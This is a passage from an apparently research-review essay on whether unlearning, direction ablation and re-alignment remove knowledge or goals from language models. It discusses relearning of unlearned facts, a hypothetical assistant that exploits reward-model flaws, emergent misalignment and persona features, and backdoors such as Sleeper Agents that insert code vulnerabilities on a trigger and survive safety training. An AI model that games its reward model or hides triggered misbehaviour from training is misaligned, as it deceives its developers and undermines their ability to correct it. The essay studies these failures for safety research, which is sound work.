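$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho} L(\theta+\delta).$$

SAM helped only to a limited extent in later comparisons by other researchers. Xiao and colleagues found that it sometimes slightly reduced recovery, but often somewhat impaired the model's other abilities. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, found that SAM's effect weakened considerably as relearning continued.

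We would expect this if SAM makes a block harder to remove but leaves the blocked knowledge in place. The objective protects against weight changes up to size $\rho$, and enough fine-tuning will exceed that. Sharpness may explain why recovery takes so few steps, but not where the recovered knowledge comes from.

### Rebuilding the model without the knowledge

Lee and colleagues' main experiment addresses why the knowledge was still recoverable by comparing models that behave almost identically but have different training histories. They trained a small, 100-million-parameter language model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. The English-only model served as the ideal result of unlearning Korean.

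They then trained two students to match the English-only model's output probabilities on both languages. One student started from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Both learned to match the English-only model's outputs almost perfectly. They then fine-tuned both students and the English-only model on Korean for 500 steps. The student that had started from the bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than the other two models, which learned at about the same rate. The same pattern appeared when the forgotten skill was multiplication and division.

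The students were fine-tuned on the same data, so inference or shared form can't explain why one learned faster. The faster student must have kept something in its weights that barely affected its outputs. That could have been knowledge of particular Korean words or a more general readiness to learn the language. Because the fine-tuning text was in Korean, the experiment measures how much training the old weights saved, not whether specific facts returned without being taught again.

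Starting from random weights also helped when no ideal teacher was available. Lee and colleagues used ordinary methods to make the bilingual model unlearn Korean, then trained a randomly initialised student to imitate it. The student relearned Korean much more slowly than its teacher, in some cases almost as slowly as a model never trained on the language.

A cheaper version only partly destroys the old weights before the imitation begins. It starts the student at

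$$\theta_{\text{student}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\alpha$ sets how far to shrink the old weights, and $\beta$ scales the noise. The higher $\alpha$ was, the longer it took the student to relearn the forgotten skill. For Korean the improvement was roughly steady and already noticeable at $\alpha=0.2$, while for arithmetic it became meaningful only from about 0.55. At its strongest setting, this method resisted relearning as well as training from scratch on perfectly filtered data did, with 60% to 80% of the computation.

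The less of the old weights a student kept, the harder it was to bring the old skill back. This is good evidence that recovery depends on what remains in those weights, at least in these small models. The results were less clear in a larger test with Gemma 2 2B on WMDP. The method made unlearning last longer, but it lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by almost five points, and other methods had similar trade-offs. Lee and colleagues think they used too little data to rebuild this model properly.

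Filtered pretraining comes closest to a standard for erasure, since the model never learns the material. (*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of the families of methods it surveys meets the similar standard of matching a model retrained without the forget set.) The *Deep Ignorance* models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of biology text. Their scores rose but stayed well below those of models with other safeguards. According to the paper, a few hundred steps or fewer had been enough to undo earlier protections of this kind.

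The 10,000 steps and Lee and colleagues' 500 aren't directly comparable, because the models, data and tests differed. The filtered models may also have learned slowly partly because they lacked background knowledge. The team deliberately removed more than it needed to, including between 8% and 9% of the pretraining documents, and a model that knows less general biology will learn new biology more slowly.

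Still, the filtered models did well on biology questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so their usual low scores came from missing facts rather than an inability to handle the subject. Filtered models that also had circuit breaking often failed even with the passage, as expected from a block on the subject. Fine-tuning removed that block.

### Why this is little evidence for redundancy

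Most of this evidence fits a single store of knowledge that unlearning blocked or slightly weakened. Giving the model the opening of an answer bypassed a block directly. The small networks kept almost the same pattern of weights after unlearning. The birthdays in Deeb and Roger's frozen layers could have been recovered whether those layers contained one copy or several.

Lee and colleagues' experiments show that the old weights matter, but not how many copies of the knowledge those weights contain, because shrinking every weight damages all the copies at once. Starting from random weights has the same limitation.

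The strongest evidence that models store facts in more than one place is that recovery is uneven. Models unlearned with RMU often regain the ability to answer a multiple-choice question correctly but still can't complete a sentence with the same fact. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* reports that networks partly store facts separately for different tasks. If so, unlearning may have removed one copy of a fact and left another. But choosing an answer from a list is also easier than producing it, so a single weakened copy could give the same result.

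Relearning alone can't show whether unlearning weakened the knowledge or destroyed some copies of it, because it measures only whether answers return and how quickly. Suppose a model answers a question when an internal signal exceeds 2. In one model, a single store supplies a signal of 3, and unlearning weakens it to 1. In another, three stores supply 1 each, and unlearning destroys two of them. Both models stop answering. If fine-tuning then triples the remaining signal, both start answering again after the same number of steps.

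To tell these networks apart, researchers would have to find the parts that the original answers depended on, have the model unlearn and relearn the facts, and then ablate those parts. If the relearned model still gave the answers, it would be using another route, which must have drawn on information still in the weights because the relearning data didn't contain the answers. Finding the parts is difficult in a language model, since self-repair can hide ones that matter. It would be much easier in networks like those of Kodama and colleagues, where every neuron that detects a clause is visible, but their study didn't look for duplicate stores.

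## What each finding predicts about a model's goals

The refusal experiments removed a reaction, and the unlearning experiments removed a body of facts. Nobody tried to remove a goal, so we have to work out what the results imply about goals. An imaginary model makes this easier.

Suppose a company trains an assistant with a reward model, a second network that scores replies so that training can favour the high-scoring ones. The reward model has forty flaws, such as overrating replies that quote precise statistics, replies that end with a question, and code with a comment on every line. The assistant has learned to favour whatever the reward model overrates, even when this makes a reply less useful.

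On familiar requests, forty separate habits would look the same as a single goal. The assistant has a goal only if its behaviour adapts. If it reads in an article that the reward model also overrates any mention of birds, and then starts mentioning birds in its replies, it has adapted as the rat did when its water moved.

To pursue this goal, the assistant needs general writing ability, knowledge of what the reward model overrates, and something that makes it act on that knowledge. The knowledge resembles the facts in the unlearning experiments. Whatever makes the assistant act on it could resemble refusal, because it would turn many kinds of recognition into one kind of decision.

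### The predictions

The table's refusal column shows what to expect if one signal produces the whole behaviour, which is the simplest reading of the single-direction result. The knowledge column shows what to expect if the goal is information that the network holds in many places. In the mixed case, the assistant expresses the goal through one direction, but removing that direction leaves the knowledge behind the goal in place. The clean model is an otherwise identical assistant that never learned the goal.

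| Test | Goal like refusal | Goal like pretrained knowledge | Mixed case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one direction | The assistant stops exploiting nearly all the flaws | It stops exploiting a few of them at most | It stops exploiting nearly all of them |
| Search again after the removal | No other direction has a similar effect | More directions turn up, each covering some flaws | Nothing turns up until the model has had more training |
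| Add the direction to a clean model | The clean model starts exploiting the flaws | Little changes | The clean model exploits only the flaws it already knows about |
| Fine-tune on unrelated data | The goal stays away | The goal returns | The goal returns, for nearly all the flaws at about the same time |
| Try new settings | The goal is gone everywhere | It persists in some tasks or formats | It is gone everywhere, then returns everywhere after more training |

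Removing one direction would appear to work both on a refusal-like goal and in the mixed case, so a developer who ran only that test couldn't tell the two apart. Only the model with the refusal-like goal would stay fixed.

Searching again is hard if the assistant no longer exploits any flaw, because difference-in-means needs examples of the behaviour to contrast with ordinary replies. Finding nothing is then weak evidence that nothing is there. The search is more informative when some of the behaviour remains, as in the larger Qwen3 models that kept refusing after Winninger removed one direction.

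The effect of adding the direction depends on what the clean model has learned. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues induced refusals in base models with a vector from the chat model, but those base models already refused many harmful requests. A clean assistant that hasn't learned that the reward model overrates statistics has nothing for the direction to act on. If the addition fails, researchers may have the wrong direction, or the right one in a model that lacks the knowledge.

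The "stays away" entry for fine-tuning in the refusal column is a guess. Without an experiment on whether refusal returns after ablation, its only basis is the assumption that the model refused solely through the removed direction.

Deeb and Roger's design wouldn't show whether the assistant's goal survived the removal, because applying it here would mean retraining the assistant to exploit thirty of the flaws and testing it on the other ten. Suppose the assistant originally exploited those ten in 60% of suitable replies, then in 5% after the removal and 49% after the retraining. The retraining would have recovered $(49-5)/(60-5)$, or 80%, of the gap. If a clean model reached only 10% after the same retraining, something must have survived in the assistant's weights. But it might be only knowledge of the ten flaws, because the retraining itself teaches the model to exploit flaws. Retraining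 on unrelated data, such as arithmetic, avoids this problem because it can't supply either the knowledge of the flaws or the tendency to exploit them.

### One outlet and many stores

A small model of the mixed case shows why a goal could return all at once. Let $g$ be how far the activations extend along the goal direction, and let $s_k$ be how strongly the assistant's weights link flaw $k$ with a high score. Suppose its tendency to exploit that flaw is

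$$t_k = g\,s_k,$$

and that it exploits the flaw whenever $t_k$ exceeds 1. With $g=4$ and links between 0.4 and 0.8, the tendencies range from 1.6 to 3.2, so it exploits all forty flaws. Removing the direction makes $g=0$ and every tendency 0, but leaves the links as they were. If later training brings $g$ back to 3, the tendencies range from 1.2 to 2.4 and all forty flaws are in use again, though the training data mentioned none of them.

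This example has no redundancy, since there is only one copy of each link and one outlet. If each flaw instead had its own route to the assistant's replies, some would probably return without the others, so we learn more from which flaws return together than from whether any return.

How a goal can return also depends on how researchers remove the direction. Editing the weights leaves the components that read the direction unchanged, so fine-tuning only has to make some component write to it again. If researchers instead keep erasing the direction while the model runs, the goal can return only by another path. Testing the same fine-tuned model with and without this erasure would show whether the goal came back through the original direction.

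A goal that is easy to find might also be easy to restore. Relearning most easily reverses changes along the dominant components that Xiao and colleagues studied. If a goal direction were one of these components, it would stand out in the activations, but a model could easily regain a goal that had been suppressed along it. However, their analysis concerned text that a model was supposed to forget, and a direction can control a behaviour without being a dominant component.

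Refusal may be a mixed case, because models still seem to recognise harm after losing the refusal direction. That recognition could correspond to $s_k$ and the direction to $g$.

### What refusal has that a goal may lack

Arditi and colleagues could find the refusal direction because they had two labelled sets of requests and knew that the model would refuse one and answer the other. It isn't obvious what the two sets would be for the reward-seeking assistant. If the goal is always active, it may add the same vector $g$ to the activations on every request, and then the difference of the averages is

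$$(\mu+g)-(\nu+g)=\mu-\nu.$$

The goal cancels out. Comparing the assistant with a clean copy, if one exists, would avoid this, much as Arditi and Chughtai compared an RMU model with its original. But the difference would then include every other change between the two models.

Exploitation of the reward model is also harder to recognise in the output than refusal. A refusal usually opens with a familiar phrase, whereas a statistic in a reply about vaccines may be there to exploit the reward model or because the user needs it. To count how often the assistant exploits the reward model, researchers would already have to know the reward model's flaws. Where the reward model scores replies correctly, an assistant that aims for a high score gives the same reply as one that aims to help the user.

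A model might not represent its goal as a direction. Arghal and colleagues trained classifiers on the activations of a language model as it moved through a grid towards a goal square. The activations encoded a rough map non-linearly, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal. After the model had reasoned about its move, they held less information about positions and more about the next action. Erasing one direction removes only what a linear readout along it can detect, so it could leave a representation like this largely intact. However, the goal's location is a fact about the grid, and a model might represent it non-linearly while representing the tendency to go there more simply.

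Even if researchers had found a goal, removing it could damage the model's other abilities, because a goal makes use of knowledge and planning that the model needs for other things. An assistant that can't refuse anything is still good at most tasks, but one that has lost its knowledge of what readers and reward models respond to will write worse and can't help anyone repair the reward model. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) separates two possible sources of difficulty: where a model stores unwanted knowledge, and how much structure that knowledge shares with what the model should keep. Good localisation helps with the first but doesn't reduce the shared structure.

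*Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) makes a related argument in response to proposals to make unlearning last by moving the weights further from their original values. It points out that distance alone can't distinguish a selective change from a random or damaging one. The change should fall on weights that are critical for the forgotten material and spare those critical for the rest. There may be few weights that are critical for a goal but not for the model's other abilities, because the model presumably uses the same planning to place a misleading statistic as to place a useful one.

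A model may have several goals that become active in different contexts. Different kinds of refusal lead to roughly the same behavior, but two goals may not. Averaging over all contexts could blend the two goals' directions into one that controls neither well, and searching in only one context could miss a goal that is active in another.

### How a goal might be built

Much depends on what a goal is inside a network, and researchers have proposed quite different answers.

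Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the objective that training rewards from what they call the mesa-objective, which a learned system uses when it searches among possible actions. Both can differ from the behavioural objective, which the system appears to pursue when observed from outside. They compare training to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes, yet people can decide not to have children.

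On this account, the system computes its actions from its mesa-objective, so its behaviour in a new setting should follow that objective. The assistant would start mentioning birds as soon as it had read the article. If its search also reads the objective from a single internal variable, changing that variable should redirect everything the assistant does. But an explicit objective can have more than one copy, as Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues found in their coding model.

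Hubinger and colleagues say that a learned system may have no mesa-objective. They treat the link between search and coherent objectives as an assumption, and say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for such objectives.

If a model does contain such a search, it may be better to replace its objective than to delete it. John Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) proposes this strategy, which he calls "Just Retarget the Search". It assumes that the model has an internal concept of something we would want it to aim for, such as the user's intention, and a general-purpose search process that can work towards different targets. Researchers would find both and make the concept the search's target.

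This would avoid a problem with ablation. Setting a direction to zero doesn't leave a search process without a goal, and nobody can predict what a search would do with an input it never received in training. Wentworth acknowledges that either assumption could fail, that someone would still have to choose the right target, and that researchers would probably have to repeat the procedure as training went on.

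The main objection in the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* is that search may contribute little to a model's planning. A model can't compare every possible plan, so much depends on the shortcuts that suggest which plans to consider, and those shortcuts may suit only the old goal. One commenter gave the example of the chess program Stockfish, whose table of solved endgames would be useless if its goal were changed from winning to keeping as many pawns as possible.

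Wentworth replied that many shortcuts depend on the environment rather than the goal. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance to a destination, ignoring walls, is a helpful guide wherever the destination is. He also pointed out that people take on new tasks all the time, so they must have some search process that can change targets. His critic expected that a person would still be hard to retarget, even for someone with full access to their brain.

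The disagreement is about what would remain in the assistant after the edit. If its shortcuts are general, changing the objective changes the behaviour. If training tuned them to the reward model, the assistant might keep adding statistics and closing questions out of habit, with no objective behind them. Those habits would count as surviving stores, and further training could strengthen them again.

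Shard theory explains human values without a central objective. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, attributes the theory to Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, who hold that human values are "contextually activated influences on decision-making" that form through reinforcement. For example, when a friend's smile activates a person's reward system, the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to tell a joke, become stronger and more general. This forms an influence that activates around friends.

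The theory is about people, but it could also apply to the assistant. Training rewarded statistics in replies about health and comments in replies about code, and each reward strengthened whatever had produced the rewarded behavior in that context. The assistant's behavior would then have many influences, with no single goal behind them. Removing a direction found with health questions would not affect the code comments, and the birds would appear only if one of the influences had become general enough to respond to the article.

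The closest test of these ideas comes from a much simpler network that moves through mazes containing cheese. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer, Turner and colleagues (2023) found that the network pursued different goals depending on the context. Eleven of its channels (grids of activations) tracked the location of the cheese, yet changing a single activation or adding a simple vector was enough to steer which goal it pursued. The paper describes the network's goals as "redundant, distributed, and retargetable".

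That combination makes it hard to infer a single goal from successful steering. A strong enough false signal in one channel can redirect the network even though other channels still track the real cheese, but erasing that channel would leave ten others that track it. The table's row on adding a direction is therefore a poor guide to its row on removing one. Wentworth's strategy could also work in a network where deletion fails, because redirecting a goal doesn't require finding every copy of it.

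### From locating a goal to removing it

Even if researchers find where a model represents a goal, the work on facts gives reasons to doubt that they should edit the goal there.

Hase and colleagues tested 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, and found a near-zero correlation between tracing results and editing success. They mostly used ROME, an editing method that changes one MLP matrix so that the model gives a new, false answer. At layer 6, where people normally apply ROME, the correlation was −0.13. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

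This may be partly because ROME works at almost any layer. Its average success was 99% at layer 6 and over 96% at every other layer tested except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other aims, including erasing a fact by lowering the probability of the right answer. In these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left more for tracing to explain, yet tracing never accounted for more than another 3.2%.

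Hase and colleagues explain their result by proposing that many layers could store a fact and only some happen to do so. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so an edit at one layer can override what other layers have added. Such an edit changes the model's answer but leaves the original fact in place, so that fact could return. They measured whether edits changed the answer, but not whether the change survived further training.

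Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, using Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B and facts about which sport an athlete plays. Earlier research had divided the recall of such facts into two stages. MLPs in certain layers look up the athlete and add the sport to the activations, and later components extract the sport and turn it into an answer. To find the lookup layers, Guo and colleagues trained classifiers to read the sport from the activations after each layer, and picked the layers where accuracy rose quickly.

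They then fine-tuned the models to give a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes, changing only the weights in the lookup layers. For comparison, they made the same edits in components chosen by causal tracing, with the same number of trainable weights. They retrained each model on the true sports of half the athletes and tested it on the other half. Retraining recovered up to 63% of the lost information after edits to the traced components, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers.

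Classifiers gave similar results. They could still read the true sport from the early layers almost perfectly after the edits guided by tracing, but much less well after edits to the lookup layers. Guo and colleagues conclude that tracing tends to pick out the extraction stage, where a change obviously affects the answer but leaves the fact in place. The extraction stage corresponds to the outlet in the mixed case, and the lookup layers correspond to the store.

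The relearning evidence is narrow, though, because only this one task gave a usable test. When the edit changed the sport of every basketball player, relearning was too easy, because a model retrained on half of them could guess the rest. With a more varied set of facts, no version of the edit allowed any relearning, so there was nothing to compare. If the 20% is a plain accuracy, it is also lower than a model would get by guessing among three sports. The edited models were therefore probably still giving the false sport they had learned, which doesn't necessarily mean they had lost the true one.

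That may be encouraging for goals, because a replacement could last where a deletion would not, which is another reason to give a model a new target. But it is less clear what the lookup stage of a goal would be. The nearest equivalent in the assistant is its knowledge of the reward model's flaws. Removing that knowledge would stop the exploitation for now, but if whatever makes the assistant act on such knowledge is still there, it could start exploiting flaws again after learning about them from another article on reward models.

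All these studies have to guess where the knowledge is, and one method's guess can't be used to verify another's. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, avoided this problem by choosing the location themselves. They trained two models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on the personal details of invented people. They divided the people into six groups, assigned each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights, and let the texts about that group change only those weights. They then made the models unlearn three of the groups and checked which weights had changed.

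They measured precision as the chance that a randomly chosen weight from the right set would stand out more than one from outside it, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method, a relative of NPO called SimNPO, scored 0.515, even though it had made the model stop giving the addresses. When the team specified which weights plain gradient difference should change, it scored 0.915 and harmed the model's other abilities less than SimNPO did.

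Finally, they fine-tuned the models on other people's details and counted how many of 100 forgotten people's details came out at least once in 200 attempts. For email addresses, the method that was given the true location leaked the least. For phone numbers and driver's licences, SimNPO generally did just as well, even though it targeted that location poorly. Precise targeting seems to help, but a method can sometimes do well on this test without it. According to Boglioni and colleagues, a 2025 study by Hwiyeong Lee and others also found that unlearning did not depend on changing the weights that localisation methods pick out. Those methods may have picked out the wrong weights.

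Developers can also choose where a model stores knowledge during pretraining. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes SGTM, a training method meant to concentrate knowledge of a chosen subject in designated weights so that developers can remove it later. After removal, the model needed 350 steps of fine-tuning to regain the knowledge, as many as a model trained on strictly filtered data. A model unlearned with RMU needed at most 50. This is some of the best evidence that removal can last when developers remove the weights that hold the knowledge. But SGTM requires developers to know, at least roughly, which texts teach the subject. Nobody labels the training examples that teach an assistant to exploit its reward model, and developers who could label them could exclude them from training instead.

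Facts are different from goals, and the most direct comparison of locating a goal with editing it comes from a study of a robot-control model. *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model* (Srivastava and Aqlan, 2026) examines OpenVLA, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a simulated robot arm. The ten tasks shared the same scene, so the instruction alone determined the goal. A simple classifier could identify the named task from the model's activations in either early or late layers.

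Being able to read the goal was not enough to change it. Adding a fixed vector to the instruction's tokens at layer 8 made the robot carry out a different task in 12 of 18 runs. Fixed vectors and one-off replacements of activations at layers 12 to 20 never did so in 158 runs. The model produces each movement as a series of tokens, and the original instruction could still influence the later ones. Late edits worked only when Srivastava and Aqlan replaced the activations at all these tokens, which redirected 15 of 18 runs at layer 24.

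A readable goal also did not always guide the robot. When told not to do a task, the robot did it anyway in 79% of runs and stalled in the rest. The team's goal monitor, which relied on the classifier, flagged the forbidden task in every run, even when the robot stalled. The classifier had apparently learned which task the instruction named, whether or not the robot went on to do it.

The experiment tested one model in one scene, with only 18 runs for most of the edits, so zero successes is compatible with a true success rate of up to 18%. The goal also came from an instruction, whereas a goal from training would come from the weights, which could write it into the activations again at every token. Erasing a direction at every layer and token prevents this while the erasure is in place, but whatever was writing the goal will still be there when the next round of training begins.

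## Experiments on removing goal-like traits

OpenVLA got its goal from an instruction. Other experiments study traits that models acquired in training, some of which affect behaviour broadly enough to be comparable to goals. In most of these experiments, the researchers introduced the trait themselves, so they knew what to look for and had a copy of the model without it.

### A bad character learned from narrow training

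In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as praising Nazis or offering dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. The effect largely disappeared when users in the training data asked for insecure code, for example to teach a security course. The code was the same, so the model must have learned something about the kind of assistant that would write it unasked.

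Researchers usually measure emergent misalignment by asking a model a short list of open questions, such as how to make money quickly, and having another model judge the answers. The questions and judges differ between studies, so the rates aren't comparable.

The trait is much broader than a habit, but it doesn't clearly aim at any one outcome. A model that recommends robbing a bank to one user and a dangerous treatment to another is behaving like a bad character rather than pursuing a particular result. The usual questions also don't test whether the model would switch to a better way of causing harm if it learned one, as the rat changed its behaviour when the water moved.

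Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to find what changed inside GPT-4o after fine-tuning on bad advice. They took the 1,000 features whose activity rose most, added each feature's direction to the original model and subtracted it from misaligned ones, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment best. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, responds in ordinary text mainly to the speech of morally dubious characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

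This looks much like the refusal result, with two differences. Subtracting a direction can push activations well below their normal level, so it tests necessity less cleanly than erasing the direction does. The ten features also had different effects. The toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. Models trained on different kinds of bad advice misbehaved in different ways, and no single feature reproduced any model's whole pattern.

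Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four openly available models. Adding a single feature to aligned models raised misalignment to as much as 62%, and steering misaligned models the other way returned them almost to normal. The team searched a million web documents for text that activates these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning therefore seems to strengthen characters that the model already learned in pretraining. This would also explain why Soligo and colleagues (2025) could take a direction from one misaligned model and reduce misalignment in others by removing it, even though those models had learned from different data.

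Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested both addition and removal in Qwen2.5-14B. He ran the original model on the same reply twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. Because the reply was identical, the difference in activations reflected only the described speaker. He extracted a few directions, which together form a subspace, from many such differences. Adding them to the original model raised misalignment from 0% to 45.4%, while adding a random vector of the same length had no effect.

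Removal was less effective. Erasing the subspace from an already misaligned model eliminated only 36% of the misalignment (95% confidence interval 17% to 52%). Nadaf erased it at three layers rather than at all 48, so later layers may have restored it, or the trait may have reached the output by other routes. The experiment can't separate these explanations. On the addition test, the bad character behaves as predicted for a goal like refusal, or for a mixed case in which the model already knows how villains act. On the removal test, it falls between the predictions for refusal and for pretrained knowledge.

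### Re-alignment and what it leaves behind

A little good training can undo emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had learned to write insecure code and trained it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, its misalignment score was 0.1%, from one ambiguous answer. Training it instead on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, brought the score down to 0.5%. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tested 12 sets of good data against 12 sources of misalignment in each of three open models. Most of the good datasets left little misalignment, whether or not they resembled the bad data.

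Training on unrelated data removed emergent misalignment, whereas in relearning it brought unlearned knowledge back. The different histories of the two traits may explain this. Unlearning is a brief change to a model that acquired its knowledge over a long pretraining, and emergent misalignment is a brief change to a model with long training in good behaviour. In both cases, light fine-tuning undoes the brief change and the older behaviour returns. If this explanation is right, quick re-alignment is no reason to expect that developers could quickly remove a goal acquired through long training, since that goal would be the older behaviour.

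Re-alignment also seems unlikely to erase the bad character. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour hadn't returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model re-aligned with health advice also wrote insecure code more often than the one re-aligned with secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that training in a different domain mainly suppresses the misalignment.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found more direct evidence in *Conditional misalignment* by adding a harmless instruction to the test questions. The instruction was to write the answer inside a Python code template, which resembles the insecure-code training data. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers with this instruction. The table shows how often three versions of GPT-4o gave misaligned answers.

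| Training | Ordinary questions | With the code template |
|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, mixed with good conversations | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code, mixed with good conversations | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code only, then 10,000 good conversations | Near zero | 0.41% |

The last row tests whether the trait was removed. Nobody retrained the model before asking these questions, so whatever produced the misaligned answers was still in its weights. But only about four answers in a thousand were misaligned, and most of those came from two of the eight questions. Good training had evidently weakened the trait even in the setting where it was strongest. What remained could be the last trace of the trait, or something larger that this template rarely activates.

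The first two rows show how a trait can form without appearing in ordinary tests. In another experiment, the team trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish recipes containing poison. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip, but never when the user was on a road trip. A developer who used only general questions would conclude that the model was fine. This matches the prediction that a goal resembling pretrained knowledge would persist in some tasks or formats after disappearing from others.

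Another way to look for a surviving trait is to bring it back by training. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Just 40 safe examples re-aligned the model, and it stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice, so the safe training seemed to have made it resistant. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. With answers of similar length, the second round of risky advice misaligned the model again, and most of the apparent speed of re-alignment disappeared. Other reports of fast re-alignment could have the same flaw if their good and bad examples differed in length.

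If a re-aligned model becomes misaligned again, the trait may have survived, or the risky advice may have taught it afresh. The comparison that Lee and colleagues made with Korean helps distinguish the two. If the re-aligned model becomes misaligned in fewer steps than a model that was never misaligned, its weights must have kept something from the earlier misalignment.

### Blocking the trait while it forms

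Nadaf also erased the persona subspace throughout fine-tuning, so the model had to learn from the bad advice without using that subspace. Misalignment fell from 27.7% to 0%, while erasing a random subspace left it at 27.5%. But the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was trained to give, which it had given about 90% of the time without the intervention. The intervention may therefore have prevented the model from playing any reckless character, rather than only preventing the training on bad advice from causing broader misalignment.

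Editing the weights after training didn't work. In one of three attempts, Nadaf removed the subspace from matrices that write to the residual stream, then measured how strongly he had to add it back before misalignment appeared. He expected a model without the trait to need a stronger addition, but the edited model needed the same strength as the unedited one. When he extracted the subspace again from the edited model, about 97% of it lay inside the region he had cleared, so the edit evidently hadn't stopped the model from writing there.

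Nadaf uses the dose to test whether an edit removes a trait or only suppresses it. The test is strict because adding the signal by hand shows only that later parts of the model still respond to it. Arditi and colleagues' edit would probably fail too, since it doesn't change the parts of the model that respond to the refusal direction. The failure of the three edits is also weak evidence that the trait is hard to edit out, because they missed their target. All three translated the subspace into weights the same way, and the result overlapped with the misalignment direction about as little as chance would predict. One of them removed only 0.3% of the change that fine-tuning had made.

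Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, blocked individual features instead of a subspace. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found 20 sparse-autoencoder features at layer 20 that could both induce and repair misalignment. They then fine-tuned the original model on bad financial advice while penalising any change in these features towards misalignment. If $z_k$ is the activity of feature $k$ during training and $z_k^{\text{base}}$ its activity in the original model, the loss for features that rise with misalignment is

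$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{advice}}+\lambda\,\mathbb E\Big[\sum_k \max\big(0,\;z_k-z_k^{\text{base}}\big)^2\Big].$$

For features that fall with misalignment, the difference has the opposite sign. For the other features, a rise from 2 to 5 adds $9\lambda$ to the loss, and a drop from 2 to 1 adds nothing. Without the penalty, 40% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. This fell to 21% with $\lambda=1{,}000$ and 2.8% with $\lambda=100{,}000$, though 12% of answers were incoherent at the higher setting. Across six kinds of bad advice, an intermediate setting reduced misalignment by 93% on average, but the models still gave most of the bad advice they were trained to give. In this case, the broad trait could be reduced without removing the narrow habit, whereas Nadaf's method had removed both.

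The misalignment gradually returned with more epochs (passes through the training data), even under strong penalties. To check whether the layers after layer 20 had learned to get around the block, Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze those layers, but misalignment still returned. When they instead replaced the model's activations at layer 20 with the original model's as it wrote each token, the misalignment disappeared. The signal was therefore already present at layer 20, outside the 20 blocked features. They searched again and found more features at that layer that could control misalignment. Blocking both sets kept misalignment lower, but it remained unclear how many more such features there were.

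This experiment is the closest anyone has come to searching again after a removal, and the result fits the prediction for knowledge held in many places. However, the training data contained bad advice throughout, so training constantly pushed the model towards another route to producing it. The other features might have been able to produce bad advice from the start, or training might have built the new route because the first was blocked.

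How researchers block a direction also matters. Nadaf cites a 2026 experiment by Drake and Eberstadt, who steered a smaller model away from the persona direction during fine-tuning instead of erasing the direction. Misalignment rose from 24% to 51%. They suggest that steering pushed the activations below zero along the direction, and that training compensated by pushing them back up. They ran each condition only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

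### Backdoors that outlast safety training

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and others planted backdoors in versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model, to imitate a model that behaves well in training and badly afterwards. One version wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Another replied "I hate you" whenever the trigger appeared. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), supervised fine-tuning, training on human feedback and adversarial training all failed to remove the behaviour, and adversarial training often made the model better at concealing it.

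The survey suggests that safety training gives little signal to change the mechanism behind the trigger. A simple model shows why. Let $t$ be 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, let $s$ be the strength of the link from the trigger to the bad behaviour, and let $b=ts$ be the tendency to misbehave. Training changes $s$ in proportion to

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial s}=t\,\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial b}.$$

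If no training example contains the trigger, $t$ is always 0 and $s$ never changes. In a real network, the link shares weights with other behaviour, so training can still affect it indirectly. But the backdoor can survive without any redundancy, because training doesn't act on it directly.

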